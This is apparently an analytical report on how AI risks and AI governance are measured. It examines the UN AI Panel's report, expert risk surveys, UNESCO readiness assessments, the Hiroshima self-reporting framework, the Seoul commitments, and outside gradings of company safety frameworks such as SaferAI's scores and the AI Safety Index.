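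The UN Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report agree that tests are unreliable, that developers hold too much of the evidence and that governments face an evidence dilemma. This agreement adds little new evidence for the claims, because the two groups were not very independent. Both include Bengio, and the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma, the reliance on developers' goodwill and insufficient governance instruments. On those points the UN report mostly repeats the earlier assessment. The agreement does show that the Panel, a more varied group of 40 people, was willing to endorse these claims.

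The Panel cites individual studies for the other five measurement problems. This is somewhat better, although both reports draw on a young field with few studies.

The Panel's report and the earlier International AI Safety Report use much the same evidence on jobs but reach different conclusions. The Panel compares a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young Americans in exposed occupations with Danish data showing almost no effect. It takes this contrast as evidence that AI has different effects in different institutional settings. The International AI Safety Report instead explains that a fall among young workers can disappear in a national total. This is more convincing, because the Panel compares young workers in one country with workers more generally in another. Still, the difference shows that the Panel made its own judgements rather than copying the earlier report.

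Bengio and colleagues explain why experts disagree about loss of control, whereas the Panel describes the danger without the views of those who doubt it, even though its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The Panel covers disagreement better on economics, where it sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

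### Scientific independence and political legitimacy

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains why such a body is difficult to design. Governments trust a panel that listens to them and reflects their circumstances, while scientists trust one that is free to publish unwelcome findings. Without enough government involvement, the panel's reports may be irrelevant to policy, but too much damages its credibility. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

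In the UN bodies on climate change and biodiversity, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists keep control of the evidence. This process takes six or seven years for a climate assessment and about three for a biodiversity assessment, so an AI report on either schedule would be out of date by publication. During the negotiations on the AI Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence, and the Panel ended up largely independent of governments.

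The Panel also had to write its own rules, because the negotiators couldn't agree on detailed ones and left them out of the resolution. For climate and biodiversity, all the member states together decide how the scientists handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disputes. Oweke thinks the Panel can still earn authority if it is open about its procedures and uses rigorous methods to choose evidence and review drafts.

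The preliminary report only partly meets these conditions. It describes a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones but no procedure for reviewing drafts, and it shows signs of haste. For example, the summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter makes this claim only about the United States and uses 1940 as the baseline. These errors are minor, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught them.

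The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an alternative design that would have given politics a formal role. An advisory council could have changed the wording of a report by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This was meant to encourage political support without requiring unanimity. The risk is that, if governments had held the council's seats, they might have removed findings they disliked, such as the preliminary report's citation of a study across 37 countries showing that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably.

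The Panel's independence from companies is a widespread concern. Oweke doubts that the UN can protect the Panel from the influence of big technology companies when four Panel members have their main jobs at such firms. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Developers hold much of the evidence, so a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build and test models.

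Tucker and colleagues want the declarations of interest made by AI Panel members to be published. They also want the Panel to have a conflict-of-interest committee, with rules on when members must step aside. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its declarations, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The AI Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't disclose how much each gave or on what terms. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. Publishing the declarations would be an easy way to let others check.

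Their point about evidence is harder to answer. The Panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments, yet many of its claims about what AI can do come from developers or organisations close to them. Its account of Mythos, for example, cites Anthropic's announcement and an article by Firefox's developers. There may have been no better source, but the Panel could have stated how much it discounted a company's claims about its own product.

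In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) finds a bias in the definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that leaving out the people who design and train these systems makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. He accepts that the report elsewhere blames harm on design and deployment decisions. The report also states that private firms decide what safeguards their models have. His concern still has some force, because governments may copy the definition into law without the pages that qualify it.

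### The cost of leaving out military AI

The Panel interprets its non-military mandate strictly. It excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks, which is why its list of evidence gaps mentions only non-state groups. Governments therefore cannot learn from the report whether AI is making state weapons programmes more dangerous, even if published research offers an answer.

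The exclusion also deprives the Panel of evidence relevant to civilian AI. Armed forces may have learned a good deal about how people behave when a machine recommends a decision and they have little time to check it, or about how an opponent can feed a system false information. Hospitals and power companies face versions of the same problems. The skill that found old flaws in widely used software is equally useful to criminals, network engineers and military hackers, but the Panel may consider only its use by the first two.

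There are reasons to exclude military AI from the Panel's mandate. Armed forces keep much of their research secret, so a chapter on it might have been thin. Some governments might also have refused to create a panel with authority to examine their weapons, and the resolution would probably have been harder to pass without a vote. The subject still comes up at the UN, and diplomats had no Panel assessment of military AI to work from when the Security Council met on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. A photograph published with *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) shows Bengio at that meeting.

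## Surveys of experts and assessments of national readiness

In May 2024, three-quarters of the experts in a UN survey were concerned or very concerned that governments' use of AI in armed conflict would soon do substantially more harm. Of the 14 kinds of harm they rated, only damage to the integrity of public information worried more of them. However, military AI is outside the UN Panel's mandate.

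Neither surveys of this kind nor assessments of national readiness involve testing an AI system.

### The Global Pulse Check of 2024

The office of the UN's technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024, for the advisory body that later recommended creating the UN Panel. The office invited people from its own contacts and the advisory body's. It then asked early respondents for more names and approached regional networks, to reach parts of the world often left out of such discussions.

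The United Nations report covers 348 respondents from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group, a UN bloc that includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The respondents included 72 Americans, 14 Canadians and 14 Chinese nationals.

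Respondents used five-point scales to rate whether AI development and adoption would speed up over the next 18 months, and how concerned they were that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread. They rated the 14 kinds of harm in the same way and could add comments. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and 89% expected adoption to speed up. Average concern was highest among African respondents (4.26 out of 5) and lowest among those from Asia and the Pacific (3.79).

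The table shows the average concern about some of the harms, including those where the Western group differed most from everyone else.

| Harm | Western group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as a misdiagnosis | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 3.54 | 3.83 |
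| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 2.95 | 3.28 |

The difference between men and women was larger. Women were more concerned about all 14 harms, and the gap on human rights violations was 0.63 points, while the largest gap between the Western group and the rest was 0.35. An average from such a survey therefore depends a good deal on who answers. The organisers began with people they already knew, who then suggested others, so the percentages describe a network of experts and can't represent AI experts in general, even though the sample divided evenly between Western and other nationalities and the UN called it "strong, balanced".

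Fewer than half of the respondents were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions. Two years later, the UN Panel chose the loss of human control as the subject of its first thematic brief. The experts may have underestimated the problem, but the question covered only the next 18 months, so someone who expected serious trouble in 2030 could honestly have given a low rating. Although the 18 months are over, nobody can check the answers for accuracy, because respondents rated their concern rather than estimating a probability.

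### Asking for probabilities

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities in a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts took part in late 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can reveal that two people understood a question differently.

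The experts divided their probabilities for the next five years among levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something less tangible, such as democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while in the second they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These were the five most severe of the 24 risks:

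| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of the five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first from last. The probabilities are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for concentration of power runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and it reflects only variation among these experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

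The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. This sounds more alarming than it should, because the definition of a catastrophe covers very different events. The World Internet Conference report cites a projection that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. Even if that is ten times too high, the $100 billion threshold would be only about a tenth of one year's losses. Some of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore reflect very expensive crime rather than mass death. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

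The second scenario has a similar weakness because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept its description short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that the experts believe precautions would help, but a government can't tell from it which precautions to take.

Each expert gave probabilities only for risks in their own field. This makes the answers better informed, but people may choose a field because it worries them, which could push up the figures for all 24 risks. When the whole panel chose its top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

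The two surveys do not establish a trend in expert opinion. Experts worried most about false information in 2024 and about dangerous capabilities in late 2025, but the Pulse Check had no item for dangerous capabilities, and the surveys had different respondents, scales and time limits. To track changes in opinion, the UN would have to put the same questions to a similar group each year.

The Delphi panel also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for acting. These ratings are useful for assigning duties in a baseline, but they don't measure whether anyone carries them out.

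In another UN survey, on global risks in general, more than 1,100 people in 136 countries said which risks mattered most and which ones international institutions were least prepared for, according to IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks*. Their answers describe impressions of preparedness, so finding out what a country actually has in place takes a different method.

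### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, developed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help governments apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, one of the source texts for the proposed baseline. Governments had asked for a way of "identifying their status at specific moments", as UNESCO puts it. An assessment has roughly four steps:

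1. **Form a team.** UNESCO works with the government and usually a local partner. In India, UNESCO (2026) names the government's IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law.
2. **Answer a questionnaire.** It covers five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Some questions need a number, such as the share of people who use the internet, and others a description, such as how a law protects personal data.
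3. **Consult.** More than 600 people from government, universities, industry and elsewhere contributed in India, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.
4. **Publish a report with recommendations.** Chile's took about a year and advised the government on updating its national AI policy and building institutions to govern AI, UNESCO reports.

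When Chile's report came out, UNESCO was working with more than fifty countries, including some whose assessments were still in progress. Later reports include those from Bangladesh in November 2025 and India in February 2026.

Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the country's strength is its legal structure, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and describes it as a regional leader on the readiness indicators. Cambodia was at an earlier stage. It was still working on a personal data law, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Comparing the two countries reveals a practice gap that Cambodia's parliament could close.

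However, passing a law does not by itself ensure that companies and officials handle Salvadorans' data properly. That also takes a regulator with staff, a budget and the freedom to investigate the government. A country with an excellent law but no such regulator would still do well on an indicator based only on whether the law exists. National AI strategies, which fewer than a third of developing countries have, according to the UN Panel, are also easy to count, but some governments publish one and do little with it.

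The government being assessed also helps run the assessment. El Salvador's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on its report, and India's IT ministry jointly launched the Indian one. This gives the assessment team access to officials and data, and ministers may be more willing to follow recommendations they helped shape. It also gives the government a chance to soften embarrassing findings. Developers who test their own models have the same conflict of interest.

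Other UN bodies assess readiness in their own ways. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), from the UN's development agency (UNDP), draws on 26 national assessments that the agency completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. The 26 aren't a representative sample, because governments' requests and the agency's own priorities determined which countries took part. The ITU has a third framework, built from real AI projects. A ministry that works with all three may spend a lot of time answering similar questions, and the results won't be directly comparable.

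None of the three would show whether the AI systems people use in a country are safe. The UN Panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government could therefore have good laws, fast internet and well-trained teachers, and still have to rely on a foreign developer's assurance that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

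### How weights change a ranking

UNESCO's reports are mainly meant to help each country improve. An index turns similar information into a score and ranks countries. For example, the 2025 edition of the AI Governance International Evaluation Index covers 40 countries and has 43 indicators under four headings: how developed a country's AI is, the environment in which it governs AI, the instruments it uses and how effective they are.

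Combining such different things into a single score means deciding how much each one counts. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* lists the five areas that the ITU measures. The example below uses these areas, but its scores and both sets of weights are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 90 | 60 |
| Skills | 80 | 60 |
| Data | 70 | 60 |
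| Governance | 40 | 90 |
| Innovation | 80 | 60 |
| **Total if all five count equally** | **72** | **66** |
| **Total if governance counts for half** | **60** | **75** |

Country A scores higher if all five areas have equal weight. If governance makes up half the score and the other four areas share the rest equally, Country B leads by 15 points, although neither country has changed. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. Here they make governance a fifth of the total, which is reasonable for an index about investment but strange for one about safety.

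Anyone using an index to find gaps should look at the separate scores before the overall ranking. Country A's governance score of 40 is a clear weakness however the scores are weighted, but a reader who sees only that the country ranked first overall would miss it.

### The 118 countries

Probably the most repeated number about readiness to take part in international AI governance is 118, supposedly the number of countries absent from the major discussions. The UN's advisory body produced it in 2024 by counting which of the 193 UN members were parties to seven initiatives:

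- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

A country generally counted as a party to a text only if the country itself had endorsed it. Membership in the EU or the African Union was not enough. On this test, 118 countries were party to none of the seven texts, including 48 of the 54 African countries but none of the 29 in the Western group. Only the seven G7 members were party to all of the texts, and no other country could have been, because one of the texts was the G7's own.

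The advisory body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own. UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) notes that all 193 members of UNESCO approved its Recommendation in 2021, so including that one text would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The advisory body was open about the exclusion, and it fairly pointed out that a small group of mostly rich countries had written many of the texts that others might later have to follow.

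Later documents gradually dropped the qualifications attached to the number. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, credited the advisory body and listed the seven initiatives. UNCTAD's June policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), still specified that they were "non-United Nations initiatives". But UNCTAD's press release, which appears in DevelopmentAid's *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, described the 118 as "absent from major AI governance discussions". In July 2026, when the count was about two years old, the United Nations panel repeated the looser version in the present tense and named UNCTAD as the source.

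A few days later, Paula Bogantes Zamora cited the figure in the Global Dialogue's safety session, saying that 118 countries were "not meaningfully engaged" in the main discussions. Minutes later, according to the United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay welcomed the 170 countries present.

The UN later counted 163 members taking part. Even if the 30 or so absent members all belonged to the 118, nearly 90 of the 118 must have taken part. The New Delhi declaration also reduces the number of countries left out. It was endorsed by 87 countries, and only 75 were in any of the original seven initiatives. If all the endorsers are UN members, at least 12 of them must be among the 118.

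The Dialogue does not change the figure under the advisory body's own rules, because it is a UN forum and produced no text for countries to endorse. But the figure has been wrong since July 2026 as a description of who is absent from the discussions. Attendance is also a poor measure of influence, because a delegation that never gets to speak counts towards the 163 just as much as one whose wording ends up in the Summary. Tracing which countries' proposals survive into the final text would measure influence better.

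## Company reports and outside scoring

Governments that cannot test the most capable AI models themselves can still read companies' reports on their own practices. They can also use the grades outsiders give companies based on their published documents.

### Self-reporting under the Hiroshima code

The OECD opened its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code on 7 February 2025, after the G7 had asked for a way to monitor voluntary adoption, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Each organisation fills in a questionnaire, whose seven sections appear in OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*:

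- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- reporting publicly on AI systems
- governing AI inside the organisation and handling incidents
- authenticating content, for example with watermarks
- researching and investing in AI safety
- advancing human and global interests, such as health and education

Anyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can take part. OpenAI and Microsoft have submitted reports, as have the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD publishes every report in full but does not review or verify them. Organisations that report may receive recognition under a Hiroshima brand, which does not certify that they comply with the code.

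The list has 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to the end of November. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. French organisations sent no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire, so the growth may reflect a successful French recruitment drive more than a general trend.

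The new version asks model developers, application developers and deployers different questions, and it covers AI agents. When it launched in May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to OECD (2026). Six months later, about 20 of them had a report on the list.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Google seems to have done so too. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not reported at all. Mistral and Amazon pledged to use the new version but had not done so by the end of November. Amazon had reported in 2025.

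The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the 2025 reports, because the other five arrived after it came out in September. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones were more concerned with their own sector. Most organisations told users when they were interacting with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools. Companies that sell to other businesses often shared safety information only in their contracts.

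Outsiders would find some of this hard to learn. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants also said that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. But "most organisations" here means most of the 20 that volunteered to report, and each chose what to mention. The OECD also found the reports sometimes hard to compare, because frontier developers and small teams working on regional language models answered the same questions.

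### The promises made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a deadline. Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more joined later.

The companies pledged to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They also promised to assess their frontier models before deployment and to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold. Other commitments covered internal responsibility for safety and openness with governments and the public. The companies agreed to publish the details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

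Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu still counted only twelve in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline.

Publishing a framework was only part of what the companies had promised. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog, found that most of the original 16 companies had not met every component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Its examples included Meta and xAI, which are both now among the twelve with a framework.

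### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed grading of the twelve frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets in an exemplary way, with five steps in between, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

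Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Almost no company had a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. None set a proper numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

Scores are low partly because the standard is one that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Companies could thus improve a good deal without devising new provisions.

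One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, and another did the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but the study includes no statistic on how closely the scorers agreed beforehand. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

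Their criteria cover whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could earn a high score for clear thresholds that are far too lenient. The companies' definitions of disaster differ widely. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people could count under xAI's definition but not OpenAI's.

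Checking whether companies do what they promised takes a different kind of study. The closest comparison is a study of an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned those commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. When scorers disagreed, the team made the criteria more specific.

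The 16 companies averaged 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on it.

OpenAI's 83% here and its 33% from SaferAI are compatible. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate evidence that a company had done something, whereas Stelling and colleagues measured how close its written policy came to the standards of a nuclear plant. A government could quote either figure accurately, but the two give very different impressions of the company.

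Some companies also seem to have broken specific promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. An earlier draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's cyberattack skills exceeded. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which came out a month after the model.

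### Frameworks that change after grading

The xAI case suggests a wider problem, because a company can avoid breaking its promises by rewriting them. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. He looked for material changes, such as a different threshold or a "must" that had become a "may", and checked whether the company's own account of the revision mentioned them.

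Of about 300 changes to existing commitments, three-quarters weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. Including these additions, about 230 changes went toward less commitment and about 250 toward more.

Companies disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Where an account of the revision existed, it did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally referred to progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which is much harder to test, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

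Zhu reports that, across all kinds of material change, companies did not mention 30% of the changes. The figure rises to 64% after adding changes they announced only in general terms, for instance by writing that procedural commitments had changed.

The lower figure is more reliable. Claude language models did the first coding and the later checks, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. He measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Two models that had not done the original coding reached 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material. On whether the company had announced it fully, partly or not at all, they reached only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial, which doesn't affect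 the 30%. Still, no second person coded the documents, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied.

As a remedy, Zhu suggests a duty to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, which contained 86 material changes.

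Grades also go out of date when companies revise the graded documents. Six of the twelve companies that SaferAI graded, including Anthropic and Meta, have published a new version since the start of 2026, so Anthropic's 34% applies to a version it has replaced.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly, about twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that humans might lose control of), governance, and information sharing.

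Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mainly from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts from universities and nonprofits then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

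| Developer | Hiroshima report in 2026 | Safety framework | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Probably, through Google | Yes | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No | Yes | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Promised in Seoul, not published | – | D- (0.88) |
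| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | – | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | No | Yes | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | None | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No, but pledged | Promised in Seoul, not published | – | F (0.33) |

Numbers in brackets are on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage in the report gives it a C+. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is even smaller, so their order means nothing. Anthropic had or shared the best grade in all six domains, so weighting the domains differently would hardly change its position.

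No company scored above D+ on existential safety. The panel also criticised how companies test for danger. None had run trials on its main model to measure how much AI helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations.

The finding most relevant to the Seoul pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Some of the newer company frameworks also depend on what competitors do, which the Seoul pledges did not.

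The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the seven experts agreed. The indicators within a domain also had no fixed weights, so each expert could decide which mattered most. This may explain some odd results. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, while xAI, which has, received a D. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their safety teams.

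Two of the 37 indicators measure agreement or cooperation with campaigners as much as safety. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could reasonably reject that ban and still test its models well. However, two indicators are too few to explain the difference between a C+ and an F.

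Changes in grades since the previous edition may partly reflect changes in the assessment. xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F, but the institute had meanwhile added indicators on major incidents and military use, and one of the experts was new. With the military indicator, the Index covers a subject that the UN and summit processes exclude.

### How an average can hide disagreement

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking of developers, just as it can reverse a ranking of countries. When each expert chooses their own weights, averaging their overall grades can also hide the reversal. In an example with invented numbers, two experts grade two developers on three indicators and agree on every score out of 100. The first expert thinks published thresholds matter most, while the second thinks outside testing does.

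| | Developer A | Developer B | First expert's weights | Second expert's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk thresholds | 80 | 40 | 60% | 20% |
| Outside testing before release | 30 | 70 | 20% | 60% |
| Incident reporting | 40 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| **Total, first expert** | **62** | **48** | | |
| **Total, second expert** | **42** | **60** | | |

The first expert puts A ahead by 14 points, while the second puts B ahead by 18. If a publisher releases only the averages, readers see 52 for A and 54 for B. They might conclude that both experts found the developers about equally safe, when neither did. Publishing each expert's scores without names would avoid this and still let the experts be frank.

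If Developer B has outsiders test its models but publishes nothing about the tests, anyone scoring from public documents has to change B's 70 to a zero. B's total from the second expert then falls from 60 to 18, although its models are as safe as before.

### Developers' objections and the graders' replies

The most obvious objection to outside scores is that companies, like Developer B, may do more than they publish, and they can have good reasons for not publishing it. Wang and colleagues accept that describing how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, and that most of the White House commitments did not require publication, but they argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover only what companies ought to document publicly, since a framework that leaves out the important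 parts can't be used to hold anyone to account.

Both replies justify asking for more disclosure, but neither makes a low score proof of bad practice. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also has to assume that official company reports are true, so scores can be too high as well as too low. A company with careless staff would still do well in most of these exercises if its documents were excellent.

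Organisations that took part in the Hiroshima process strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage participation. The objection has some merit. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and the institute criticised it after it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. However, OpenAI still came first in risk assessment, and an unranked report gives a company little reason to do better than its competitors. Stelling and colleagues argue that public comparison can motivate companies that care about their reputation with regulators and future employees.

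Another objection is that the graders expect too much of a young industry. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a meeting linked to the Paris summit said thresholds like those in other industries are hard to set for AI because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have little history of incidents to learn from. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. Cohere similarly said it left self-replicating AI out of its framework because studies of the danger use immature methods. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for explaining what it had excluded. That seems harsh when experts disagree so much about loss of control, although uncertain evidence is also a reason to keep watching a risk.

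The hardest disagreement is about whether a developer should pause when others do not. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI graded allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer had already built a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. This reasoning can be correct for one company on one occasion, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Reviewers for the Index made this criticism of the whole industry. An agreement among developers or a law could solve the problem, but a better grade for whoever pauses first probably would not.

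Outside scorers and companies would disagree less if independent auditors had access to the companies' internal information. An auditor could confirm that Developer B's tests took place without publishing details a thief could use. Bengio and colleagues found that no standardised external audits of the frameworks existed. Government institutes do test some models, but testing a model doesn't show whether its developer follows its own rules.

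The law may eventually make self-reports more reliable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones that are hard to break.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

On 6 July 2026, the day the Global Dialogue opened, Rebecca Finlay's organisation, Partnership on AI (2026), announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where companies, governments and other groups will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess these records using a method that people from several sectors help design.

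This is close to what Finlay proposed in Geneva, and it would combine self-reporting with outside assessment in one place. The hub will also track actions that come out of international summits, which could make it easier to see who has kept their promises. But organisations will write their own entries, as they do for the OECD. Finlay wants a "verified" baseline, but the announcement includes no method of verification. It names two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks and a series on AI for middle powers from the think tank New America, and neither develops frontier models.

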